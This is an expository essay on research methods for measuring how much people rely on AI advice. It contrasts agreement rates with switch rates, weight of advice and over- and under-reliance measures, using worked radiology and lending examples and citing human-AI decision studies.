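# Why agreement with AI advice is not evidence of reliance on it

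## Agreeing with advice, being influenced by it and relying on it

In AI-assisted decision-making, an AI system supplies a prediction or recommendation and a person makes the final decision. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Steyvers and Kumar, 2024) includes medical diagnosis, finance and the courts among its examples. Researchers usually want to know how much people depend on the AI, and one common measure is how often the person's decision matches the AI's. Matches are easy to count but harder to interpret, because the person and the AI can give the same answer without either having affected the other.

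Suppose fracture-detection software marks a thin line on a wrist X-ray as a fracture, and the emergency department radiologist reading the image reports a fracture too. The radiologist may have spotted the line at once and would have reported it without the software. Or the radiologist may have seen nothing and been about to report a normal wrist when the mark drew attention to the line. In both cases, the patient gets a plaster cast and the hospital's files record a fracture finding from both the software and the radiologist, so nobody can tell from those entries which happened.

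People can agree with an AI system without having seen its advice. *The AI implementation gap in trauma radiography* (Gurabi, Hosseini-Begtary and colleagues, 2026) compared radiologists' reports at one centre with the output of BoneView, a commercial fracture detector. The radiologists had no access to the software for a first batch of 1,174 cases, from November 2023; the researchers ran it on the archived images afterwards. Radiologists and software still agreed in about 84% of these cases, and none of that agreement can have come from advice.

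The same batch shows roughly how cases might divide between the two histories. It contained 621 confirmed fractures, and the published figures imply that the software flagged about 545 of them. Working alone, the radiologists had found roughly 482 of those 545 and missed the other 63. If the software had been running live and the radiologists had accepted every correct flag, the files would show 545 agreed fractures, 482 with the first history and 63 with the second. Similar misses occurred in *Artificial intelligence‐based diagnosis of non‐displaced femoral neck fractures*, a study of hip fractures where the bone has cracked without shifting. Radiologists missed 15 of 197 on plain X-rays, and the software missed 2.

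In February 2024 the radiologists in the study by Gurabi and colleagues could consult the software if they wished, and their agreement with it rose by three percentage points, to about 87%. The software's influence may not explain this rise, because the February patients were different people and the software was more accurate on their images (94.1%, against 90.7% in November). That greater accuracy could by itself have brought the software's results closer to a competent radiologist's reports.

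### Influence and the counterfactual

AI advice is an answer that an AI recommends to a person who makes the final decision. The person's unaided answer is the one they give, or would have given, to the same case without seeing the advice. The final decision agrees with the advice when the two match, and the agreement rate is the share of cases in which they do. Anyone with records of the advice and the final decisions can compute this rate.

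Advice influences a decision when it makes the final decision different from the one the same person would have made on the same case without it. Establishing influence therefore requires comparing the final decision with an unaided decision that may never have been made, which philosophers and statisticians call a counterfactual. The radiologist who saw the line at once would have reported "fracture" without the advice, so the advice had no influence on the decision. The one who had seen nothing would have reported "normal", so the advice changed the decision.

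The comparison must be between the same person's answers to the same case, with and without the advice. Another radiologist's opinion of the same image is not enough, since that radiologist may be more skilled or more tired. The first radiologist's record on other images is not enough either, since those images may be easier. If one radiologist reads the same image twice, with and without the advice, researchers must account for the chance that the radiologist remembers the first reading. In practice, researchers use a substitute, either asking for an answer before they show the advice or looking at how people decide when they never see it. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) uses initial answers where the data contain them and a control group without AI where they do not. A control group, though, gives only an average over people, so it cannot supply any particular person's unaided answer.

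The distinction between trust and reliance is fairly settled. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) draws it in the usual way: trust is a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, while reliance concerns whether people act on that party's advice. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, likewise treat trust as an attitude and reliance as observable behaviour. They point out that a person may have to rely on a system without trusting it much.

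Acting on advice can mean doing what the advice recommends or doing it because of the advice. Suppose a friend tells a walker that the bridge is to the left, and the walker was going left anyway. The walker relied on the friend only in the first sense, in which agreement is enough for reliance. The second sense makes reliance much closer to influence. Ordinary usage leans towards the second, since to rely on something is to depend on it. Researchers have measured reliance both ways, however, and according to *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) the literature does not define even "appropriate reliance" well.

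### When the advice appears

How much a researcher can learn about influence depends heavily on when people see the advice. In a concurrent design, the advice appears together with the case, and the researcher records the advice and the final decision. In a sequential design, the person answers first, then sees the advice and may revise, so the researcher also records the person's initial answer. Decision scientists call this the "Judge Advisor System", with the person as judge and the AI as advisor. Steyvers and Kumar also describe designs in which people must ask for the advice or wait for it.

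Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) compared the two main designs in *Who Goes First?*. Nineteen veterinary radiologists checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Those in the "one-step workflow" saw the X-ray together with the AI's confidence in each finding and a red triangle beside each finding that the AI had flagged. Those in the "two-step workflow" saw only the X-ray at first. They entered provisional diagnoses, clicked a button to see the AI's output, and could then change their answers. If a two-step radiologist's final answers include a finding that the AI also flagged, the researchers can check whether the radiologist had marked it before seeing the AI's output. They can't check this for a one-step radiologist, who saw the AI's output from the start.

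A provisional answer is good but imperfect evidence of what someone would have answered without the AI's advice. Someone who has to commit to an answer first may look harder than someone who can already see the AI's answer, and may then be reluctant to change it. Someone who does change their answer may have done so because they looked at the image again, not because of the advice. Fogliato and colleagues found that radiologists who gave a provisional answer before seeing the AI's advice agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. This suggests that asking for a provisional answer affects the final one.

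The concurrent design has a more basic problem, which Tejeda, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *AI-Assisted Decision-making*, called a "fundamental ambiguity in data interpretation". When human and AI agree in a concurrent study, the human may have changed their judgement to follow the AI's advice, or may have reached the same judgement independently. The researcher cannot observe any change directly because the study does not record an earlier judgement. A sequential study does record one, but asking for a first answer departs from practice in many workplaces, where people see the AI's recommendation immediately because this simplifies the work and saves time. Tejeda and colleagues instead used a statistical model to estimate the missing unaided answers.

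### Eight combinations

The unaided answer, the advice and the final decision can each be right or wrong, which makes eight combinations. Raees and Papangelis list all eight. Earlier, *AI Shall Have No Dominion* (Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, 2023) systematised such patterns and applied its methods to four medical case studies. The last two columns below hold for questions with only two possible answers, such as "fracture" and "no fracture".

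| Row | Unaided answer | AI advice | Final decision | Does the final decision match the advice? | Does it differ from the unaided answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Yes | No |
| 2 | Wrong | Wrong | Right | No | Yes |
| 3 | Wrong | Right | Wrong | No | No |
| 4 | Wrong | Right | Right | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Yes | Yes |
| 6 | Right | Wrong | Right | No | No |
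| 7 | Right | Right | Wrong | No | Yes |
| 8 | Right | Right | Right | Yes | No |

If the wrist is broken, the radiologist who saw the line unaided belongs in row 8 and the one who missed it belongs in row 4. If the line is only a harmless shadow, a radiologist who would have mistaken it for a fracture without the software belongs in row 1. This is a shared error, in which the AI is wrong and the person would have given the same wrong answer unaided. A radiologist who would have called the wrist normal, but reports a fracture because of the software, belongs in row 5. This is an induced error, a wrong final decision that the person would not have made without the advice. Both errors serve the patient equally badly, but switching off the software would prevent only the induced error.

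Without the column of unaided answers, row 1 looks the same as row 5, 2 the same as 6, 3 the same as 7, and 4 the same as 8. A concurrent study can directly observe only which of these pairs a case belongs to. The person's final answer agrees with the AI's in rows 1, 4, 5 and 8, but only in rows 4 and 5 did the person switch to it from a different answer.

Rows 2 and 7 look odd because the person starts with the same answer as the AI and then rejects it. That could happen if they distrust the system enough to count its support against an answer, or if they reconsider the question. Tejeda and colleagues assume in their model that it never happens.

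When a task has more than two possible answers, a person and an AI can both be wrong and still disagree, so agreement has to be checked separately from correctness. In the experiments by Tejeda and colleagues, participants sorted noisy images into 16 categories. A participant could mistake a cat for a dog while the AI mistook it for a bear.

### Why the choice of measure matters

Researchers disagree about which of these rows are relevant to reliance. Some equate reliance with agreement, so that people rely more on an AI the more often their final decisions match its advice. Others separate agreement with correct advice from agreement with wrong advice, and count the latter as over-reliance. A third group holds that one has to compare the final decision with the person's unaided answer, as *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) does.

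Defining reliance as agreement or as influence can lead to very different conclusions from the same data. Suppose two loan officers each decide 100 applications with AI advice, and each agrees with the AI on 95. The first would have reached the AI's answer unaided in 93 cases, and followed the advice in 2 of the other 7. The second would have reached it unaided in only 60, and followed the advice in 35 of the other 40. The advice therefore changed 2 of the first officer's decisions and 35 of the second's. The second officer was not necessarily careless, since following the advice was sensible if the AI was right in those 35 cases. But a manager who wants to know whether staff defer too much to the system would surely want to tell the two officers apart.

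UK data protection law places restrictions and safeguards on significant decisions about people that are "solely automated", meaning that no human is meaningfully involved. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates this area, says in *How do we ensure individual rights in our AI systems?* that a key part of monitoring is to analyse how often human reviewers accept or reject an AI's output, and why. If reviewers routinely agree with the system and cannot demonstrate that they have genuinely assessed its outputs, their decisions may count as solely automated. The ICO is right not to treat routine agreement alone as enough.

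That condition may be harder to meet than it sounds. The ICO's *Human review*, part of its audit material, includes among its expectations a log of when and why reviewers override the AI. Each loan officer would have five entries in that log. The first officer's 93 independent judgements would not appear in it, because they matched the AI's.

The ICO's draft guidance in *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) lists several marks of meaningful involvement in automated decision-making (ADM). One is that a human should review the decision at a point that ensures "actual impact on the outcome". That impact is the difference between the applicant's outcome and what would have happened had the AI decided alone. An agreement rate is informative about this difference, and here each officer changed the outcome in five cases out of a hundred. The rate doesn't show how many outcomes the AI changed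 compared with an officer working alone, which was 2 for the first officer and 35 for the second.

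## The case for measuring reliance by agreement

The simplest way to measure reliance is to count how often people end up with the AI's answer. In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) define the "agreement fraction" as the number of tasks on which a person's final prediction agreed with the model's, divided by the total number of tasks. This is the agreement rate for one person, so the two loan officers who each matched the AI on 95 of 100 applications both have an agreement fraction of 0.95. Yin and colleagues present the fraction as a measure of trust, and *Misplaced Trust* (2020) lists agreement among the most common measures of trust in such systems. But the fraction measures what people do, not how they feel about the model, so it is better described as a measure of reliance.

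Other researchers also count agreements, but do so separately for cases where the AI was right and cases where it was wrong. Both approaches have advantages besides convenience.

### Following advice as observable behaviour

In *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) define reliance as the behaviour of adhering to or overriding AI recommendations. The person in their framework can always override, so letting a recommendation stand and rejecting it are both ways of using that power. Anyone can observe which one happened.

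Their definition does not refer to what the person would have decided alone. That may be a strength in the many workplaces that use concurrent advice, the setting for which Schoeffer and colleagues designed their framework. If the recommendation is already on the screen when a loan officer opens the file, the officer may never form a separate opinion, but researchers can still calculate the agreement rate because it doesn't require an earlier answer.

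Asking for a first answer can also change the final one, as the study of veterinary radiologists suggested. Schoeffer and colleagues found a similar pattern when they reanalysed the image-sorting data of Tejeda and colleagues. Participants who answered first adhered to the AI less often than those who saw its advice immediately, and their final decisions were less accurate. Researchers who want to know how people behave when they see the advice immediately therefore have some reason not to ask for a first answer.

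### What random assignment adds

One objection is that some of the agreement would have happened without the advice. The baseline agreement is the share of cases in which a person's unaided answer already matches the advice. Defenders of the agreement rate can reply that an experiment does not have to measure this baseline, as long as it is the same in the groups being compared.

Suppose a bank randomly divides its loan officers into two halves, telling one that its AI is 60% accurate and the other that it is 95% accurate. All the officers see the same applications and the same recommendations. With enough officers, the two halves should be about equally likely to reach the AI's answers unaided, say on 70 applications in 100. If the first half agrees with the AI on 76 and the second on 85, this shared baseline cannot explain the gap of nine. The bank can conclude that the stated accuracy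 caused the gap, even if it never learns the baseline.

Yin and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind with 1,994 people recruited online. Participants read descriptions of forty speed dates and predicted whether one of the two people would want to see the other again. Some heard nothing about the model's accuracy, while others heard that it had been 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% on earlier data. Everyone saw the same model predictions. People agreed with the model more often when its stated accuracy was high. Before participants had any feedback, stated accuracy accounted for 3.6% of the variation in how often they agreed. Halfway through, they learned that the model had been right 80% of the time so far, and after that the figure fell to 0.7%.

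The method works only if the groups face the same cases and the same advice. In Yin and colleagues' second experiment, some participants used a model that was right 55% of the time and others used one that was right 100% of the time, but the two groups saw different speed dates, so the researchers did not compare their agreement. In the third experiment, they gave everyone the same tasks and predictions in the second half so that they could make the comparison.

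Their design was sequential, so readers can check agreement against a measure that uses first answers. Yin and colleagues also calculated how often people switched to the model's answer when they had started with a different one. Switching also rose with stated accuracy, so both measures led to the same main conclusion, which supports the case for agreement. But agreement was less sensitive. Before the feedback, stated accuracy accounted for 6.1% of the variation in switching, compared with 3.6% of the variation in agreement. After the feedback, no two groups differed significantly in agreement, while five pairs still differed in switching.

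### Splitting agreement by whether the AI was right

A high agreement rate can occur whether people follow all of an AI's recommendations or only the correct ones. Raees and Papangelis object to using alignment with the AI as the only metric because people can perform well with an accurate system by merely complying with all its suggestions. To separate compliance from good judgement, researchers need to know which recommendations were correct.

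With that information they can define two kinds of failure. Over-reliance is accepting wrong advice, and its rate is the share of wrong recommendations that the final decision agrees with. Under-reliance is rejecting right advice, and its rate is the share of right recommendations that the person rejects. Someone who follows all the advice has an over-reliance rate of 100% and an under-reliance rate of zero. Someone who can perfectly distinguish right advice from wrong has a rate of zero for both.

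An experiment by Liu, Lai and Tan on AI explanations shows why it is useful to separate agreement with right recommendations from agreement with wrong ones. According to the reanalysis by Schoeffer and colleagues, participants who saw static explanations followed about 86% of the recommendations, and the AI was right about 67% of the time. The figures in the reanalysis imply that participants followed about 85% of the right recommendations and 87% of the wrong ones, so the high overall rate is not a sign that they had found a helpful tool. They were no better than chance at picking out the AI's mistakes, and they were less accurate than the AI alone.

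### Two experiments on over-reliance

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested whether an interface could make people accept fewer wrong suggestions. Their 199 participants looked at photographs of meals and tried to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time and otherwise suggested replacing the second highest. Some conditions showed participants the suggestion and an explanation immediately, while others made them click to see the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or give their own answer first. The researchers call these obstacles "cognitive forcing functions", meaning devices that push people to think before they accept a suggestion.

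Buçinca and colleagues defined over-reliance as the percentage of the AI's wrong answers that participants agreed with. When the AI was wrong, a participant could follow its mistake, make a different one or get the answer right. The percentages below are for choosing which ingredient to remove.

| When the AI was wrong, participants... | Suggestion shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|
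| followed the AI | 64% | 48% |
| made a different mistake | 27% | 26% |
| chose correctly | 8% | 27% |

The obstacles seem to have led participants to answer correctly in some cases where they would otherwise have followed the AI's mistakes, while other mistakes stayed about as common. This effect was not visible in overall accuracy, which was 56% with immediate suggestions and 57% with the obstacles. The result was weaker for the complete decision, in which participants also had to choose the best replacement. The over-reliance rates for that decision were 30% and 26%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Buçinca and colleagues also had a group without AI, which chose the right ingredient 49% of the time on the questions where the AI erred.

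*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) adopted this definition for five studies with 731 participants. Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. People in pilot studies were right about 83.5% of the time on their own, so the AI's accuracy gave participants no special reason to defer to it. The researchers chose four exits because, on a question with two answers, someone guessing at random would agree with wrong advice half the time and appear to over-rely. With four exits, this happens only a quarter of the time.

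The researchers argue that people over-rely on AI strategically, weighing the effort of checking it against the benefit of being right. When participants saw only the AI's answer, they over-relied more in medium-sized mazes than in small ones. Highlighting the AI's proposed path on the maze made no clear difference in small or medium mazes, but it reduced over-reliance in large ones, where following a highlighted line is much easier than solving the maze alone. Writing the path out as "left, up, right" helped less than highlighting it. When the highlighting turned blue where the AI's path went through a wall, over-reliance fell to zero, though only 15 people saw that version.

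In the fourth study, the same people also over-relied less when a correct answer earned them 50 cents than when it earned one cent. Yin and colleagues had detected no effect of a ten-cent bonus on total agreement. The tasks were very different, and thinking harder may not help much with theirs, which was predicting who wants a second date. But total agreement could also hide such an effect, because a more careful person may accept more of the right advice and less of the wrong advice, leaving the total unchanged.

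### Which accuracies a level of adherence permits

Schoeffer and colleagues work out how adherence and accuracy constrain each other when a question has two possible answers and the AI does better than chance. Let *a* be the AI's accuracy, *h* the share of recommendations the person adheres to, and *w* the share of all decisions in which the person adheres to a wrong recommendation.

Final decisions are correct in two situations. The person may adhere to right advice, which happens in *h* − *w* of all cases. Or the person may override wrong advice. Wrong advice makes up 1 − *a* of the cases, and the person follows it in *w* of them, which leaves (1 − *a*) − *w*. Adding the two gives

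final accuracy = *h* + (1 − *a*) − 2*w*.

Once *a* and *h* are fixed, the person's accuracy depends only on *w*. *w* cannot be larger than *h*, the share of advice they follow, or 1 − *a*, the share of advice that is wrong. It also cannot be smaller than zero or *h* − *a*, since someone who follows advice more often than the AI is right must follow some wrong advice. These limits on *w* give the range of accuracies possible at a given level of adherence.

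Take the example that Schoeffer and colleagues use, with an AI that is right in 7 cases out of 10 and a person who adheres in 7 out of 10. The formula becomes 1 − 2*w*, with *w* anywhere from 0 to 0.3. Final accuracy can therefore be anything from 40% to 100%. With only ten cases there are four possibilities:

| Wrong advice followed (of 3) | Right advice followed (of 7) | Over-reliance rate | Under-reliance rate | Correct final decisions (of 10) |
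|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 0% | 0% | 10 |
| 1 | 6 | 33% | 14% | 8 |
| 2 | 5 | 67% | 29% | 6 |
| 3 | 4 | 100% | 43% | 4 |

The agreement rate is 70% in every row. A person who could not tell right advice from wrong would, on average, follow 70% of each and have an accuracy of 58%.

Unlike Buçinca and colleagues, Schoeffer and colleagues apply "over-reliance" to the whole set of decisions. People over-rely if their adherence is higher than the AI's accuracy, and under-rely if it is lower. By that definition nobody in the table over-relies, not even the person in the last row, who accepted every piece of wrong advice. The definition helps identify when perfect accuracy is out of reach, but it cannot show whether someone is catching the AI's mistakes.

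Even so, the adherence level is sometimes enough to show that a person and an AI together cannot do better than the AI alone. To do better, they need adherence above 2*a* − 1, where *a* is the AI's accuracy. If the AI is 90% accurate, that threshold is 80%. An officer who accepts only 75% of such a system's recommendations cannot improve on it, however well they choose which ones to reject.

The framework can also distinguish between two interventions that look equally good. Schoeffer and colleagues imagine people who follow half the recommendations of a 70% accurate AI and cannot tell which are right, so their final accuracy is 50%. One type of explanation lowers adherence to 30% and another raises it to 90%, and both raise final accuracy to 60%. With the first, people follow only right advice, although they reject much of it. With the second, they follow all the wrong advice and reject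 only right advice. Their accuracy improves only because they follow a fairly accurate AI more often.

Schoeffer and colleagues score the quality of reliance from 0 to 1 by where final accuracy falls within the range possible at a given level of adherence, and they recommend the score for comparing studies. But a score may be lower because people adhered more often, even if they were no less discerning. With a 70% accurate AI, a person who cannot tell right advice from wrong has an expected score of 0.5 when adhering to half the recommendations, but 0.3 when adhering to 70% of them.

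The framework is a good argument for splitting agreement because its formula doesn't use the unaided answer. A bank that wants to know how accurate its decisions are and how many of the AI's mistakes its staff fail to catch needs only the advice, the final decisions and the correct answers.

### What these measures assume about unaided answers

If relying on advice only means doing what it recommends, researchers can measure reliance by agreement without assuming anything about what people would have answered unaided. By this definition, the radiologist who had already seen the fracture relied on the software. But researchers often mean more than this by reliance. Buçinca and colleagues introduce over-reliance as following wrong suggestions when "the person would have made a better choice on their own", but their percentage leaves out that condition. Vasconcelos and colleagues write that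 over-reliance can be seen as "foregoing agency and accountability to the AI", but a person who would have made the same mistake without the AI has not obviously given up either.

If reliance means depending on the AI, any measure of it requires an assumption about what people would have decided alone. Treating a single agreement rate as a measure of dependence requires assuming that people would seldom have agreed with the AI without seeing its advice, so that most of the matches come from the advice. Comparing agreement rates between two groups requires only the weaker assumption that both groups would have agreed with the AI equally often without the advice.

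The over-reliance rate rests on the assumption that people would seldom have given the AI's wrong answers unaided. This is safer to assume in some cases than in others. Vasconcelos and colleagues tried out their mazes on six people working without AI, and kept a small maze only if all six solved it. Participants who chose the wrong exit in one of those mazes probably would not have done so alone. But the researchers dropped any medium or large maze that all six had solved, so people working alone would probably have made some mistakes in the ones that remained.

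A competent person who never saw the advice would still match it more often when it was right than when it was wrong. So when people agree with right advice more often than wrong advice, this shows good judgment of the advice only if the gap is larger than the one in their unaided answers.

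## The case for comparing decisions with the unaided answer

Researchers who collect an answer before showing the advice can measure how often people would have agreed with the AI anyway. Many of them look for reliance only in cases where that first answer differs from the advice. If a radiologist already thinks a wrist is broken when the software flags a fracture, she will report a fracture whether she trusts the software or ignores it. If she first thought the wrist was normal, her final report shows whether she kept her own answer or adopted the software's.

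The measures built on this idea are easiest to compare on the same data. Suppose a radiologist, Ana, reads ten wrist X-rays. For each one, she gives an answer, sees the AI's advice and then gives a final answer. Her first answers stand in for her unaided ones, although giving them may have affected her final answers. The last column refers to the eight combinations of right and wrong answers set out earlier.

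| Case | Truth | First answer | AI advice | Final answer | Row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fracture | Fracture | Fracture | Fracture | 8 |
| 2 | Fracture | Fracture | Fracture | Fracture | 8 |
| 3 | Normal | Normal | Normal | Normal | 8 |
| 4 | Normal | Normal | Normal | Normal | 8 |
| 5 | Normal | Fracture | Fracture | Fracture | 1 |
| 6 | Fracture | Normal | Fracture | Fracture | 4 |
| 7 | Fracture | Normal | Fracture | Fracture | 4 |
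| 8 | Normal | Fracture | Normal | Fracture | 3 |
| 9 | Normal | Normal | Fracture | Fracture | 5 |
| 10 | Fracture | Fracture | Normal | Fracture | 6 |

The AI is right in seven cases. Ana's first answer is right in six and her final answer in seven. Her final answer agrees with the AI's in eight cases, but in five of those she had given the same answer before seeing the AI's.

### The switch rate

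The switch rate is the share of initial disagreements in which the person ends up adopting the advice:

switch rate = (cases switched to the advice) ÷ (cases where the first answer differed from the advice).

Ana's first answer differed from the advice in cases 6 to 10, and she adopted the advice in 6, 7 and 9. Her switch rate is therefore 3/5, or 60%, while her agreement rate is 80%. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) reports both measures, as "switch fraction" and "agreement fraction".

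Agreement and switch rates can differ by much more than this. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), participants received advice from several AIs on three tasks. When the AIs were unanimous, average agreement was 99%, 94% and 94%, and the average switch rates were 88%, 67% and 65%. In one condition where the AIs were divided, average agreement on one task was 67%, but the average switch rate was 21%. Participants who started with a different answer usually kept it, though a reader who saw only the agreement rate might think they usually deferred to the AIs.

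People whose first answer matches the AI's hardly ever change it, so leaving these cases out loses little information about switching. Participants in *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (2024) changed their answer in 6 of 375 such cases. Including these cases raises the agreement rate almost automatically, whatever people think of the AI.

A serious weakness of the switch rate is that it counts a change for the worse the same as a change for the better. Suppose another radiologist, Ben, gives the same first answers as Ana but switches in cases 6, 9 and 10. Like Ana, he has a switch rate of 60% and an agreement rate of 80%. But he finishes with five right answers, one fewer than he had before seeing the advice, while Ana finishes with seven.

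*The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024) reports a lie-detection study in which participants made a guess, saw the guess of a low-, medium- or high-quality AI, and could then switch to it. When participants did not know the AI's quality, their switch rates were statistically equivalent for all three. Telling them the quality reduced switching to the low- and medium-quality AIs.

One remedy is to report how often people's final answers are right in the cases where they first disagreed with the AI. *Knowing About Knowing* includes this measure too. On it, Ana scores 3/5 and Ben 1/5.

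The other drawback is a smaller sample, because only disagreements count. In *Why not both?* (2023), participants guessed whether people earned more than $100,000 a year, with help from a model. There were sixteen main trials, and both the model and the unaided participants were right about 75% of the time. If their errors had been independent, they would have disagreed in about six of the sixteen trials. Switch rates in the four experimental groups ranged from 34% to 50%. The researchers could not detect significant differences using only the disagreements, so they described the patterns without relying on statistical tests.

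They still considered switching the stronger sign of reliance. Participants had rated their reliance on the model for each prediction, and in 29% of the trials where they agreed with it, the rating was below 3 out of 7, meaning they thought they had mostly used their own judgement.

### Weight of advice

With numerical answers, people can move part of the way towards the advice. Psychologists measure how far they move with the weight of advice:

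weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate).

A weight of 0 means the person kept their first estimate, 1 means they adopted the advice, and 0.5 means they moved halfway towards it.

Suppose Ana and the software also state the chance of a fracture. In case 6 she starts at 30%, sees the software's 80% and ends at 60%, so the weight of advice is 30/50, or 0.6. In case 8 she starts at 80%, sees 20% and ends at 60%, which gives 20/60, or about 0.33. She still reports a fracture in case 8, so it does not count as a switch, but the advice seems to have moved her by twenty percentage points. The weight of advice can therefore measure influence that the switch rate misses.

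*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) combined 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. On average, people moved their first estimate 32% of the way towards the advice when the adviser's description suggested poor advice, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested good advice. Moving halfway is often sensible, since the average of two independent estimates is usually more accurate than a single estimate, so people generally gave their own first estimate too much weight.

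The mean weight people give to advice needs careful interpretation. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), an experiment on pension portfolios, it was 0.51 among investors who revised their choice, but 0.41 once the researchers included the 77 who changed nothing. Love, Gronau and colleagues (*In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*, 2024) point out that a mean of 0.3 could come from someone who always moves 30% of the way towards the advice, or from someone who ignores it 70% of the time and adopts it completely otherwise. In their experiment, 89 participants estimated the proportions of blue and orange in a display with a machine's help, and a simple averaging model described their behaviour best.

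The formula also works poorly when the person and the software agree or nearly agree. If Ana starts at 90% and the software gives 90%, the denominator is zero and the weight is undefined. If the two are close, the weight is unstable, as *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) notes, and it can fall below 0 or rise above 1. For example, if Ana starts at 88%, sees 90% and ends at 91%, her weight of advice is 1.5, even though a three-point change might mean nothing.

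In *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization*, Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt (2015) followed the common practice of cutting weight-of-advice scores off at 0 and 1. In their first experiment, students estimated distances between European capitals. When the advice was closest to their own estimate, they kept that estimate about 80% of the time but became more confident in it. A low weight for advice close to people's own estimates is therefore poor evidence that they thought little of the adviser.

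*Mixed-effects regression weights for advice taking and related phenomena* (Rebholz, Biella and Hutter, 2024) proposes replacing the ratio with a regression that estimates, across many trials, how strongly final answers depend on first answers and on advice. This avoids dividing by a tiny gap between the advice and the first answer. But the regression still needs trials where the two differ, because it cannot separate their influences if the advice always equals the first answer.

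### Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance

Schemmer and colleagues deal with the direction of a switch by dividing the disagreements into two groups. When a question has only two answers and the person and the AI disagree, exactly one of them is right. Relative AI reliance covers the cases where the AI is right, and relative self-reliance covers those where the person is:

relative AI reliance = (first answer wrong, advice right, final answer right) ÷ (first answer wrong, advice right)

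relative self-reliance = (first answer right, advice wrong, final answer right) ÷ (first answer right, advice wrong).

Ana was wrong and the AI was right in cases 6, 7 and 8. She accepted the correction in two of them, so her relative AI reliance is 2/3. She was right and the AI was wrong in cases 9 and 10, and she kept her answer in one, so her relative self-reliance is 1/2. Ben's scores are 1/3 and 0. Both scores are needed because someone who always switches gets a perfect 1 for relative AI reliance and 0 for relative self-reliance, while someone who never switches gets the reverse.

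Schemmer and colleagues tried the measures in an experiment with 200 people, who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The AI was 86% accurate, but the researchers chose the sixteen reviews so that it was right on only half of them. One group saw just the AI's verdict, while the other also saw highlights on the words that had influenced it.

| | Verdict only | Verdict and highlighted words |
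|---|---|---|
| Relative AI reliance | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| Relative self-reliance | 71.9% | 69.5% |
| Accuracy before advice | 55.5% | 53.9% |
| Accuracy after advice | 53.9% | 56.3% |

The increase in relative AI reliance was borderline significant (p = 0.05), and the small fall in relative self-reliance was not significant. Schemmer and colleagues conclude that the highlighting helped people accept right advice without simply making them accept more advice of every kind, a conclusion that an agreement rate could not have supported.

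They also take the 71.9% as a sign that participants could recognise wrong advice, which is harder to believe. A relative self-reliance of 71.9% means that people who started with the right answer switched to the AI's wrong one 28.1% of the time, while people who started with the wrong answer switched to the AI's right one 29.6% of the time. The rates are almost the same, so participants who saw only the verdict seem to have mostly stuck with their own answers, whether the advice was good or bad. With highlighting, the rates were 30.5% and 38.9%, which suggests some ability to tell good advice from bad.

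Dividing the disagreements also makes the samples even smaller. Each participant saw eight right recommendations and eight wrong ones. Their first answers were right a little over half the time, so each score would be based on only about four reviews per person.

### Cases that start in agreement

In the remaining four rows of the eight-row table, the person and the AI are both right or both wrong at the start. When there are only two possible answers, these are exactly the cases of initial agreement. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (Casolin, Salim and Newell, 2024) compares three ways of scoring them. Raees and Papangelis do the same and write "N/A" where Schemmer and colleagues give no score.

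| Row | First answer | AI advice | Final answer | Split by AI correctness | Schemmer and colleagues | Cabitza and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Not scored | Detrimental reliance |
| 2 | Wrong | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not scored | Beneficial under-reliance |
| 7 | Right | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Not scored | Detrimental under-reliance |
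| 8 | Right | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not scored | Beneficial reliance |

Schemmer and colleagues give two reasons for leaving these rows out. In rows 1 and 8, the answer never changes, so nobody can tell objectively whether the person relied on the AI or on themselves. In rows 2 and 7, the person ends up with an answer that neither they nor the AI gave at first, and it is doubtful whether "reliance" is the right word. Schemmer and colleagues would call row 2 collaboration.

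von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, state the rule in general terms: researchers cannot infer reliance whenever the first answer and the advice are the same. This is a claim about evidence. It does not say that people never rely on advice they already agree with, and it would be a mistake to enter these cases as zeros.

Ana's over-reliance rate depends on whether we count cases where her unaided answer already matched the AI's. The AI was wrong in cases 5, 9 and 10, and her final answer agreed with it in 5 and 9, so her rate as usually calculated is 2/3. But in case 5 she had made the same mistake before seeing the AI's answer. If only disagreements count, case 5 is excluded and her rate is 1/2. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) calculates over-reliance the second way, so the "over-reliance rates" in two studies can measure different things.

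Ana's rate of under-reliance also changes. She rejected one of the AI's seven correct recommendations, or 14%, but she had already answered four of those seven cases correctly before seeing the advice. Of the three correct recommendations that contradicted her first answer, she rejected one, or 33%. Counting the other four makes her look more willing to accept correction than she was.

Leaving out half of Ana's cases has drawbacks. A hospital that wants to know how many errors reach patients should count case 5, whoever was responsible for it. A high switch rate can also rest on very few cases. Someone who disagrees with the AI once in a hundred cases and switches has a switch rate of 100%, though the advice changed only one decision. Researchers should therefore report the number of disagreements as well as what people did in them.

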